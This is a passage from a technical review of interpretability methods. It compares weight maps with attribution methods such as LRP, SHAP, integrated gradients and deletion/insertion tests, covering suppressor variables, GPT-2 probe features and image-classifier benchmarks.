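These examples show that false positives can happen, but not how common they are. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that the examples in the 2013 paper have weak signals compared with the noise. For their own test, they used a five-minute recording from electrodes inside the skull of an epilepsy patient resting with eyes closed. They cut the recording into short trials, labelled each one A or B at random, and added an artificial signal to the A trials on some of the 38 usable channels. The noise was real, but the researchers knew which channels contained the signal. They varied the number of these channels from 2 to 38 and the signal's strength from 1 to 8 times the noise.

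They trained two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a sparse method that can drop whole channels. Both gave some weight to channels without a signal, but mostly when the signal was weak, and these channels seldom ranked among the top ten. The sparse method made fewer such mistakes. Testing each channel separately, which many researchers treat as the safe alternative, also produced false positives when the signal was strong.

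The result is reassuring only under certain conditions. Top-ten rankings were most reliable when many channels contained the signal, but Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda report that in real recordings of this kind, only 2% to 20% of channels typically respond to a given condition. With 38 channels, that is at most seven, so a top ten would include at least three false positives unless the classifier gave the other channels no weight. The researchers also did not vary the correlations between channels, which cause the problem.

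The benefit of a strong signal may depend on the classifier, too. In the two-channel example, the best weights stay at (1, 2) even when the gap between the class averages is ten times as large. A support vector machine maximizes the gap between the classes, and when the signal is strong, almost all of that gap lies in the signal's direction. Cancelling noise then widens the gap very little, which probably explains why the support vector machine's false positives disappeared. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights are sometimes a reliable guide to the signal, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a real dataset is one of those cases.

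### Suppressors in gradients and other attributions

Attributions for a linear model use the same weights, so they highlight suppressors as well. Suppose the two channels have the values (−0.2, 0.5) in the condition where channel 1 averages 1.5. Noise has lowered channel 1 by 1.7 and raised channel 2 by 0.5. The score is −0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is above zero and so correct, whereas channel 1 alone would have given the wrong answer. The gradient is (1, 2). Gradient × input, occlusion and the ε rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, with a baseline of zero, all give (−0.2, 1.0). They credit the correct answer to a channel that by itself contains no information about the condition. This describes the calculation faithfully, because channel 2 did correct the error in channel 1.

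Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that popular methods give on two-feature problems like this one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports their finding that integrated gradients also gives suppressors non-zero scores, as does LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs around one input. Counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the input that would alter the decision, do the same. Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over different sets of other known features, can too, depending on how the calculation treats the unknown features.

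Wilming and colleagues propose that a method should give a feature a non-zero score only if that feature is statistically associated with the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* argues that without this property, attributions can't reliably support scientific discovery, the diagnosis of faulty models or advice on what to change in the real world. This is convincing for discovery and advice, but in diagnosis the requirement could hide the cause of a fault. If the sensor for channel 2 broke, the classifier would start making mistakes, and a map that left the channel blank would not show why.

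Checking features one at a time can also miss information. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on, neither switch alone is associated with the answer, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe therefore want to account for combinations of features without crediting suppressors. (Their example multiplies the two switches, which doesn't quite work, because each switch then affects the chance of a "yes".) They base their modified Shapley values on what would happen if someone set the other features by force. A glucose level set by force is no longer evidence about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero. The method needs a diagram of what causes what, which the data alone generally can't provide.

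Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend activation patterns to nonlinear networks. Their example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁ = x₁ − x₃ and s₂ = x₂ + x₃ have the same sign, so the best classifier uses the sign of s₁s₂. The derivative of this product with respect to the distractor, x₃, is s₁ − s₂. If s₁ = 3 and s₂ = −1, the gradient is (−1, 3, 4), so the distractor gets the largest value. PatternLocal fits a linear model around the input, then uses nearby training data to convert the model's weights into a pattern, which gives x₃ a score of zero. It did better than the other attribution methods on synthetic images that contain suppressors like x₃, but it needs representative training data near each input and images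 that line up with each other. Brain scans can meet the second requirement, but ordinary photographs usually don't.

In photographs, suppression may not be the main reason that attributions highlight uninformative features. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three training sets. In the first, they added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, they added it to half of each, so it was only a nuisance that the network might learn to cancel. The third had no watermarks. They then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two LRP rules, to the same test images with and without the watermark.

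The watermarked area received about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present, whichever set the network had trained on. Its presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, depending on the method. Whether it had been a clue or a nuisance in training explained only 2% to 3%, although networks trained with the clue clearly relied on it and did much worse when it stopped being informative. If suppression were the main cause, networks that had learned to cancel the watermark should have given it more importance than networks that had never seen one. They gave it less. (There may have been little to cancel, since training with the balanced watermarks improved performance on such images only slightly.)

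Clark and colleagues then reversed how brightness was encoded, so that darker pixels had higher values. The networks classified the pictures about as well as before, but with the ε rule, the bright watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. This fits the rule's formula, which multiplies by the pixel's value.

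## Experiments that compare weights with attributions directly

Only a few experiments have tested weights and attributions on the same network against an answer the researchers knew in advance or measured separately. In these experiments, weights do best at ranking the variables of a whole dataset and worse when the answer depends on the particular input.

### Ranking the variables of a dataset

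The result most favorable to weights comes from ecology, where researchers train small networks on tables of measurements to learn which variables matter most. A 2003 review compared eight methods for ranking the variables, but it used real data, where the true ranking is unknown. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (2004), Olden, Joy and Death simulated data with relationships they chose, so they could compare each method's ranking with the true one.

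The connection weight approach, the signed sum over paths that Olden and Jackson had proposed in 2002, performed best. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. It was also the only method that consistently ranked every variable correctly. The others identified only the first few important variables, or none.

This is strong evidence that weights can show what matters to a network overall, but explaining one decision is harder. A fixed set of weights can rank the inputs correctly for the whole dataset, even though the correct ranking may differ for individual rows. Suppose that y = 3A + B, where A and B are independent and vary equally. A then accounts for nine times as much of the variation in y as B does, and the weights correctly rank A first. But in a row where A is 0.1 and B is 2, A contributes 0.3 and B contributes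 2, so B should rank first for that row.

Smooth, nearly linear relationships also help. In a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the derivative of the output with respect to input i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(x) vⱼ

where sⱼ(x) is the slope of the sigmoid at hidden unit j. The slope is 0.25 when the unit's sum is 0 and still 0.20 when the sum is 1 or −1. If all the sums stay in that range, the slopes are nearly equal, and the connection weights are close to a fixed multiple of the gradient for every row. A ReLU unit's slope jumps between 0 and 1 instead, so a variable that raises the output at both high and low values could vanish from the ranking, as both pixels do in the two-pixel network.

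Pixels also differ from ecological variables in that a given pixel may fall on a dog's ear in one photograph and on grass in the next, whereas water temperature means the same thing in every row of a table. So there may be no true overall ranking of pixels for any method to recover.

Later tests have been less favourable to weights. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, also simulated data with known answers, including nonlinear relationships and correlated inputs. Their method replaces the values of one input at a time with random ones and measures how much of the network's predictive ability depends on that input. It ranked the inputs correctly on every dataset, and did as well as or better than connection weights. It uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any network design. As in the 2004 comparison,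 the researchers were testing their own method against its rivals. *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (2015) argues that most systematic comparisons in this field share typical shortcomings.

In a comparison on real data, Pizarroso Gonzalo (2023), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques Based on Partial Derivatives*, trained a network to predict how late United Airlines flights from New York would arrive, using five inputs: distance, time in the air, departure time, arrival time and departure delay. Garson's formula and the connection weights both gave departure delay the lowest importance, although one would expect it to be the best predictor of a late arrival. SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, ranked it first, and plots of the network's predictions also showed arrival delay rising steadily with departure delay.

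Pizarroso Gonzalo suggests that this happened because neither measure takes account of the inputs' values. An input with a small weight can still dominate the predictions if its values vary widely, just as the investment with the smaller weight produced most of the investor's capital. He was developing a competing method based on derivatives, but the predictions themselves support his criticism. He also warns that both measures are sensitive to anything that leads training to a different set of weights. (The weight measures did win on speed. In his timing tests they were the fastest methods, because they add up weights without running the network on any data, and SHAP was the slowest.)

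Researchers still use connection weights to measure importance. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* (2024) applied them to a network that reconstructs blood pressure from gene activity, while noting that no measure of importance is a gold standard. Genes that earlier studies had linked to blood pressure received relatively high scores. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the scores reflect what the network uses, since those links describe people rather than the network, which may have relied on other genes that carry the same information.

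### One map for every digit

Samek and colleagues provide the clearest comparison for images, between layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deconvolution, an earlier method from Zeiler and Fergus. Like the gradient, deconvolution works back from the class score to the pixels through the weights, but it treats ReLU units differently. The gradient keeps the backward signal at a unit only if the unit was on for the image, while deconvolution keeps it only if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the unit was on.

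In deconvolution, the image affects the result only through max-pooling layers, where the method sends the signal back to the position that held the largest value. In a network without pooling layers, deconvolution uses only the weights and the chosen class, so its output is a kind of weight map, even though it looks like an explanation of a particular image.

The two-pixel network shows this effect because it has no pooling. Deconvolution sends a signal of 1 from the output back to each hidden unit. It keeps both signals because they are positive, and each pixel receives 1 − 1 = 0. The deconvolution map is therefore blank for every input, like the expanded weights. LRP with the ε rule, by contrast, gives (3, −1) for the input (3, 1) and (−1, 3) for (1, 3).

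Samek and colleagues illustrated the same point by training a network without pooling layers on MNIST digits and showing it several images of a 3, some slightly rotated. The LRP maps turned with the digit and highlighted the relevant strokes in their new positions, while the deconvolution maps did not adapt to the image. The researchers also used both methods to explain the class "9" for a 3. LRP coloured the upper left blue, as evidence against a 9, because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop and the 3 does not. It coloured the lower left red, as evidence for a 9, because neither digit has a stroke there. Deconvolution could not show evidence against a class, because it discards negative signals at every ReLU.

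This evidence is a figure with a handful of digits, and Samek and colleagues did not attach a score to it. Half of the result also follows from the rules. Without pooling layers, a deconvolution map for a given class cannot change with the image, so no experiment was needed to establish that. The other half shows that LRP responds to the image, but not that it responds faithfully. A method that simply copied the digit into the heat map would follow the rotation just as well. The maps for "9" are more informative, because a copy of the digit would not mark missing strokes, though a reader can judge them only by whether they look sensible. (They also depend on how the network codes brightness. Both LRP rules give a pixel with the value zero no relevance, so a missing stroke can be coloured only if black has some other value.)

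Samek and colleagues' reason for wanting a separate map for each image is sound even without the figure. A map of what usually distinguishes bicycles might highlight wheels and handlebars. If something hides those parts in a particular photograph and the network still recognises the bicycle, perhaps from the cyclist, the usual features can't explain its decision.

### Features inside a language model

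*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) is the only study here that scores weights against several attribution methods by intervening in a network. It used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, and sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. It also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, only some of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. This autoencoder had 32,768 features, computed from layer 7 of GPT-2.

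Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, known as probes, to predict each sentence's label from the features at its last token. The linear probe, which is a weighted sum, classified 76.1% of the sentences correctly. The nonlinear probe, which has 32 hidden ReLU units, classified 73.5% correctly. They then scored 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of sentences. One score came from the probe's weights. The others were SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, each averaged over 2,000 sentences.

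To measure each feature's actual effect, they raised the features one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how much this changed the relative probability of "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and this effect, first for the effect's size, ignoring sign, and then for its direction. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

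| Probe | Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Linear | All three attributions | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Nonlinear | First-layer weights | −0.011 | No sign to compare |
| Nonlinear | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Nonlinear | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Nonlinear | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

With 116 features, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.09. The correlation of 0.410 is well beyond that, so the linear probe's weights predicted which way a feature would push GPT-2. The difference in size between 0.096 and 0.256 is less certain.

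The attributions' failure on direction has a simple explanation, which makes it less damaging than it looks. For a linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula:

score of feature j = wⱼ × (average of feature j in the 2,000 sentences − its average in 100 baseline sentences)

Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets departs from zero only by chance, and its sign is random. Averaging therefore loses the sign of the weight, which was the part that predicted direction. Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 0.30 in the 2,000 sentences. If its average in the baseline sentences is 0.28, its score is 0.01. If the baseline average is 0.33, the score is −0.015.

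The same formula may partly explain why the attributions did well on effect size. The difference in brackets tends to be larger for features whose activation varies more. Xie and Al-Moubayed also raised each feature in proportion to its usual strength when active, so strong features could have both higher scores and larger effects, whatever their importance. They repeated the test with equal increases, but only on 20 features, which is too few to be conclusive.

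Xie and Al-Moubayed also measured effects on GPT-2, rather than on the probe whose weights and attributions they were testing, because they wanted to know which features matter in the language model. The comparison would have been trivial on the linear probe itself, since raising feature j by d changes the probe's score by exactly wⱼd. The 0.410 therefore measures how well a probe's weights carry over to the model it reads from, not how well GPT-2's own weights explain GPT-2's output.

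For the nonlinear probe, the weight score is the length of the list of weights from a feature to the 32 hidden units:

√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

This summary of the network's weights did not predict the size of the effects, and its correlations with the three attributions were all below 0.04. But it is a poor summary. It has no sign, and it ignores the output weights, so a connection to a hidden unit counts in full even if that unit barely affects the output. The researchers did not test connection weights, which include both the sign and the output weights.

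The results for attributions on the nonlinear probe are fragile too. In the main test, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each feature only at the last token, where they had computed the scores. When they raised it at every token, the correlations for SHAP and integrated gradients fell to 0.210 and 0.152, and neither was still statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The linear probe's weights held up better, with a correlation of 0.356 for direction. In ten random draws of 20 features, the weights' correlation with direction averaged 0.320 and the attributions' correlation with size averaged 0.264, but no single draw was significant after correction. These draws came from the same 116 features, so they are not an independent replication. The three attributions agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, so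 agreement among methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

All these scores are averages, so they are a poor guide to single decisions. Xie and Al-Moubayed also computed SHAP separately for each of 100 sentences and switched features off one at a time. Among the features active in a sentence, the sentence's own SHAP scores predicted the direction of the effect better than the averaged scores did, at 0.144 against −0.311 for the linear probe. They did not include weights in this comparison, but weights would probably also have done better than the averaged scores. An active feature is usually above its average, because the average includes sentences where it is off, so its SHAP score in that sentence usually has the same sign as its weight.

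The researchers did include the weights in a test on pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. The edit either deleted the only word that expressed a feeling or added a short clause, such as "it was" followed by a positive or negative word. They checked whether each score ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also switched off features in the edited sentence to measure how much of the edit's effect each one accounted for, and correlated those amounts with the scores.

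| Score | Finding changed features, word deleted | Finding changed features, clause added | Predicting effects, word deleted | Predicting effects, clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the sentence | 0.520 | 0.792 | 0.254 | 0.536 |
| Averaged attributions | 0.509 | 0.792 | 0.163 | 0.458 |
| Probe weights | 0.503 | 0.610 | −0.099 | 0.167 |

Every method was close to chance at finding the features that changed after a deletion. Xie and Al-Moubayed suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. When a clause was added, the attributions did much better than the weights. This result fits the difference between sensitivity and contribution. The main test raised a feature by a set amount, which measures sensitivity, and the weights predicted direction. Switching a feature off measures its contribution, which is zero if the feature was inactive, however large its weight.

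But most of the attributions' lead over the weights can't come from examining the particular sentence, because the averaged scores keep most of that lead and, like the weights, are the same for every sentence. They worked exactly as well as the sentence's own SHAP scores for finding the changed features. In predicting effects, they scored 0.458, compared with 0.167 for the weights and 0.536 for the sentence's own scores. Unlike the weights, the averaged scores also reflect how much each feature's activation varies in ordinary text. Multiplying each weight by its feature's typical variation might therefore close much of the gap, at least for features like these, which, unlike pixels, are supposed to mean the same thing wherever they appear.

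## Deletion tests on trained networks

Xie and Al-Moubayed checked their scores by changing features inside the model and measuring the effect. In a deletion test, researchers similarly remove an image's pixels in the order an attribution ranks them and measure how fast the class score falls. They don't need to know in advance which pixels matter, so they can run the test on any trained network.

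The test needs only a ranking of pixels, so it could score a weight map as easily as an attribution. None of the studies described here included weight maps, but most included gradient saliency, which for a linear classifier is the weight map without its signs.

### How the test works

1. Run the network on the image and record the score of the class it predicts.
2. Compute the attribution and rank the pixels, or small patches of pixels, from highest to lowest.
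3. Replace the top-ranked patch with something uninformative, such as black, the average colour or random noise, and run the network again.
4. Replace the next patch as well, and continue down the ranking.

Samek and colleagues summarise the resulting curve as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, the sum runs from k = 0 to L, and the angle brackets mean an average over all test images. A ranking that puts the important patches first makes the score drop immediately, so a higher AOPC is better. Other papers, such as *Back to the Baseline* (2025), report the area under the curve, for which lower is better. The two measures contain the same information, because the AOPC is the original score minus the average height of the curve.

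Almost any damage to an image lowers the score, so a drop alone proves little. As a control, Samek and colleagues also removed patches in random order.

The two investments show what the test rewards. The first contributed $105,000 to the forecast of $115,000, although the second has the larger weight.

| Order of removal | Forecast after one removal | Forecast after two | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
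| By contribution (first investment first) | $10,000 | $0 | $73,333 |
| By weight (second investment first) | $105,000 | $0 | $41,667 |
| Random, on average | $57,500 | $0 | $57,500 |

Ranking by weight does worse than chance, even though the weights give the sensitivities exactly, because the test removes each investment completely and so measures contribution. A method can therefore measure sensitivity perfectly and still score poorly.

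The insertion test reverses this process, starting from a blank or blurred image and adding the original pixels, highest-ranked first. A good ranking makes the score rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better. This tests which pixels are enough for the network to recognise the class, while deletion tests which ones it needs.

The best ranking for insertion can differ from the best ranking for deletion. Suppose a network adds 1 to the score for "dog" if it detects at least one eye, and 0.5 if it detects the nose. The best order for insertion is one eye, the nose, then the other eye, which gives scores of 1, 1.5 and 1.5. This is the worst possible order for deletion. Removing one eye leaves the score at 1.5, removing the nose lowers it to 1, and removing the other eye lowers it to 0. Removing both eyes first would have given 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

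### The first large comparison

Bach and colleagues had already tested LRP by flipping single black or white pixels. Samek and colleagues extended the idea to colour photographs and compared LRP with gradient saliency and deconvolution. They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places. One classifier, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes, and another classified the ImageNet images.

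At each step they filled a patch of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, so that a patch would count as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. After 100 steps they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, deconvolution came second and gradient saliency came last. Of the two LRP rules, the ε rule did slightly better than the αβ rule. On SUN397, gradient saliency scored below the random order. (The paper gives these results only as curves, without a table of values.)

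One explanation from Samek and colleagues is that a gradient describes the effect of moving the pixels slightly in one particular direction, whereas the test replaces whole patches with arbitrary colours. That would explain a low score in general, as it does for the investments, but not why gradient saliency did better with the same classifier on MIT Places, where it beat the random order at least in the early steps. The classifier had trained on MIT Places and not on SUN397. Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients are less meaningful for images unlike its training data, and that LRP and deconvolution suffer less from this. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it separately. They think deconvolution came second because its maps are noisier, since it discards negative evidence and lets a few strong signals dominate.

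The loss of signs probably matters too. The gradient and deconvolution maps combined each pixel's three colour values into a single unsigned magnitude, so a patch that counts against the class could rank near the top, and removing it would raise the score. LRP kept the signs and ranked such patches last. In a ReLU network, LRP's ε rule with a small ε is close to gradient × input, so some of LRP's lead over gradient saliency may come from multiplying by the pixel values and keeping the signs. Testing gradient × input would have shown how much.

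All five researchers had helped invent LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour their method, since it checks only the order of the patches and doesn't use LRP's conservation principle. They also used other people's classifiers unchanged and did not tune LRP's settings. These are reasonable precautions, but the same team chose both the test and the competing methods.

The AOPC depends on the images and the network as well as the method. All the methods beat the random order by a smaller margin on the scene photographs than on ImageNet, which Samek and colleagues attribute to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, the AOPC changed with the network's accuracy during training. A higher AOPC on one network than on another may therefore be due more to the networks than to the explanations.

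Samek and colleagues also compared how well the heat maps compress, reasoning that a good map highlights the relevant regions and little else. For ImageNet, the average JPEG file was 13 KB for LRP, 18 KB for deconvolution and 22 KB for gradient saliency. A small file shows that a map is simple, but a simple map can still highlight the wrong regions.

### Comparing sums with group effects

A deletion test uses only the order of the scores. If one method scores three pixels 10, 9 and 1, and another scores them 10, 2 and 1, both methods get the same result. Ancona and colleagues designed a stricter test, Sensitivity-n, that also uses their sizes and signs.

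Ancona and colleagues began with a handwritten 0 on which two attribution methods disagreed. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, which looks like a sensible clue, but occlusion did not. When the researchers removed pixels one at a time in each method's ranked order, occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but integrated gradients had overtaken it after about 20 pixels. They suspected that no single pixel in the empty middle matters much, because the others still show that it is empty, but that removing many of them together lowers the score.

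An attribution satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set S of n features,

Σ Rᵢ (over the features in S) = f(x) − f(x with all the features in S set to zero)

Occlusion satisfies this condition for n = 1 by definition, since each score is the effect of removing one feature. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline satisfies it when n is the total number of features, which is the same as completeness. In the two-pixel network at (3, 1), for example, occlusion gives the effect of removing either pixel alone, while the integrated gradients scores add up to the effect of removing both. Ancona and colleagues proved that no method they studied can satisfy the condition for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

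Methods can still come close, so the test measured how close. It used 100 random sets of n features for each of about a thousand inputs and many values of n, and calculated the correlation between the sets' summed attributions and the actual changes in output when those features were removed. Because the sets were random, a method's scores did not affect which features were removed. The correlation ignores scale, so a method whose scores were all twice too large would still get a perfect 1.

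Occlusion best identified the few most important features, but in every experiment its correlation fell steadily as n grew. For large sets of features, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, LRP or DeepLIFT, a method similar to LRP that passes back differences from a baseline. DeepLIFT usually gave nearly the same results as integrated gradients with much less computation, but it failed on a language network that multiplies features together. In a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed, and the correlation was close to its maximum for almost every n. This network acted almost like a linear model, with each word contributing independently.

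Results were worse for Inception V3, a large image classifier. There, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a contribution wrong, which Ancona and colleagues connect with the speckled look of their heat maps. (They left gradient saliency out of the comparison, because absolute values can't represent evidence against a class.)

Occlusion is therefore the better choice for finding out whether one small mark on a scan changed the diagnosis, because it measures the effect of removing that mark alone. Integrated gradients is better for dividing the whole score among the regions of the scan, which requires scores that add up correctly for large groups.

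### Scores from 2025 and 2026

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports deletion scores for many current methods on the image classifiers VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The test images were 565 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. At each step, the researchers replaced about 520 pixels with the image's average colour. The table gives the average class score while they replaced the first fifth of the pixels, so lower is better.

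| Method | ViT-B/16 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 8.08 | 10.96 | 5.91 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 9.24 | 5.19 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.93 | 11.89 | 5.82 |
| DeepLIFT | Not tested | 9.32 | 5.29 |
| LRP, ε rule | 6.76 | 8.17 | 4.91 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 6.97 | 9.49 | 4.71 |
| LRP, γ rule | 6.40 | 7.89 | 4.43 |
| AttnLRP | 6.12 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LIME | 7.68 | 12.62 | 5.99 |
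| KernelSHAP | 7.50 | 12.82 | 5.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of the image, here 50. The γ rule is a version of LRP that gives extra influence to positive weights. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, are the methods in the study most similar to occlusion, because both cover random combinations of image regions. The networks produce scores on different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

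A version of LRP did best on every network, as in 2015, and the margin over gradient saliency is too large to be sampling error. On VGG-16, the 95% confidence interval is 7.56 to 8.23 for the γ rule and 10.55 to 11.37 for gradient saliency. The order was similar for ViT-B/16 on Pascal VOC, another collection of photographs. AttnLRP scored 2.31, the γ rule 2.37, SmoothGrad 2.67, gradient saliency 3.17 and integrated gradients 3.21.

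SmoothGrad closes about half the gap between gradient saliency and the best LRP variant on each network, even though it only averages gradients and doesn't multiply by the input. *Back to the Baseline* notes that this averaging would change nothing in a linear model, because every noisy copy of the input has the same gradient. SmoothGrad's success therefore suggests that gradient saliency scores badly partly because small input changes switch gates on and off and make the gradient jump, not only because sensitivity differs from contribution.

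Integrated gradients did worse than the plain gradient on VGG-16. One likely reason is that the method measured contributions relative to a black image, while the test filled deleted areas with the average colour. A black region on a light background therefore gets no attribution, but replacing it with grey could change the score a lot.

The settings matter about as much as the choice of method. The researchers tried up to 30 versions of the γ rule on 50 separate images, and the table shows the version that did best on their faithfulness tests. On VGG-16, that version scored 7.89, while the version that best located the object scored 10.07, which is worse than SmoothGrad. Gradient saliency has no settings to tune. These scores may therefore overstate how faithful a published LRP map is if it was made with default settings.

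The size of the removed area can also change the ranking. LIME and KernelSHAP divided each image into about 80 regions and gave every pixel in a region the same score, so they couldn't pick out the important pixels within it. They came last on VGG-16, but in a second test, which removed squares of 39 × 39 pixels, LIME (5.79) and KernelSHAP (6.14) scored better than gradient saliency (6.47). The γ rule still had the best score, 5.08.

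The study ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, so it deleted strong evidence against the class early, along with strong evidence for it. This puts methods that get the signs right at a disadvantage. The study also didn't include a random deletion order for comparison, so we can't tell from the table whether gradient saliency, or LIME on VGG-16, did better than chance.

The researchers came from several institutes, including the two Berlin institutions where Samek and some of his co-authors worked, but in this study LRP was a competitor to the new family of methods they proposed. The best deletion score among the new methods on ViT-B/16 was 6.78, and the study reports that existing LRP rules were more faithful by this measure.

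In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, a German group at other institutes, also found that LRP did well. They wanted heat maps that don't change when someone alters an image imperceptibly. They added random noise to each photograph 100 times and recorded which pixels stayed among the top-ranked ones. They kept only the pixels that they could guarantee, with high confidence, would stay in the top group after small changes to the image. Then they removed those pixels, starting with the most important, and recorded the network's confidence in the correct class.

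They ran this deletion test with twelve methods on ResNet-18, using ImageNet photographs. For maps computed at the input pixels, LRP and RISE caused the steepest drop in confidence after the first removal. RISE is an occlusion method that covers the image with many random masks and averages them, weighted by the network's score for each masked image. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network, caused the smallest drop.

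This version of the test partly measures stability. At the input level, the gradient methods other than LRP had almost no pixels that passed the noise check, so the test had little to remove. Their flatter curves don't necessarily mean that their original rankings were wrong.

Anani and colleagues also found a case in which a good score was misleading. Gradient maps computed at the network's final layer and enlarged to the size of the image showed nearly the same grid pattern for every photograph. In a separate test with four photographs arranged in a square, these maps were no better than chance at locating the photograph of the right class. Yet deleting the pixels they marked sharply reduced the network's confidence. Anani and colleagues conclude that cutting a grid out of an image disrupts the network wherever the object is. This is an instance of the wider objection that images with deleted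 pixels are unlike anything the network was trained on.

### Training a method to win the test

If deletion and insertion curves measure the quality of a heat map, a researcher could skip the theory and search for the ranking that gives the best curve. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this with a method called Ra-NEM. Trying every ranking of 50,176 pixels is impossible, so they train a second network to produce good rankings. It reads the hidden activations of the classifier, whose own weights stay fixed, and returns a score for every pixel. Each training step works as follows:

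1. The second network scores the pixels of a training image.
2. The program adds random noise to the scores, picks a random number k and keeps the k highest-scoring pixels.
3. It fills in the other pixels with black, a blurred copy of the image or random noise.
4. It runs the classifier on the result and adjusts the second network to raise the probability of the class that the classifier chose for the full image.

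Because k varies, the ranking has to work for both small and large sets of pixels, which amounts to raising the whole insertion curve. Choosing the top k is all-or-nothing and has no useful derivative, so the program uses a smooth approximation when it computes the updates. Training took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier with 10,000 unlabelled images. Producing a heat map then takes a few thousandths of a second, compared with 9 to 17 seconds for RISE.

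Møller and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 other ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, including ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Their score is the area under the insertion curve, with blurred filling, minus the area under the deletion curve, with black filling, so a higher score is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 |
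| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 |

Ra-NEM came first of nine methods on three of the four classifiers, but the comparison did not include LRP or SmoothGrad. Five training runs of Ra-NEM for ResNet-50 gave scores between 0.581 and 0.602, all above RISE's 0.568. On VGG-16, Ra-NEM came fifth. Møller and colleagues think this is because it predicts a ranking from what it learned in training, without testing any changes to the new image, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

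The order of the other methods is less stable. In this table, integrated gradients beats gradient saliency on VGG-16, the reverse of the result in *Playing the Network Backward*. The order can also change with the filling within a single study. On ConvNeXt, RISE beat integrated gradients when both curves used the same filling, whether black, blur or noise, but integrated gradients won when insertion used blur and deletion used black. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which describes another method that learns a ranking, averages its curves over black, average-coloured and blurred fillings.

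Ra-NEM was built to score well on this test, which makes it useful for judging other methods. On ConvNeXt it scored 0.468, while gradient saliency scored 0.158, so much better rankings exist, and saliency's low score can't be explained by the network being too complicated for any single ranking of pixels to do well. Ra-NEM's scores are not necessarily the highest possible, however, since RISE easily beat it on VGG-16.

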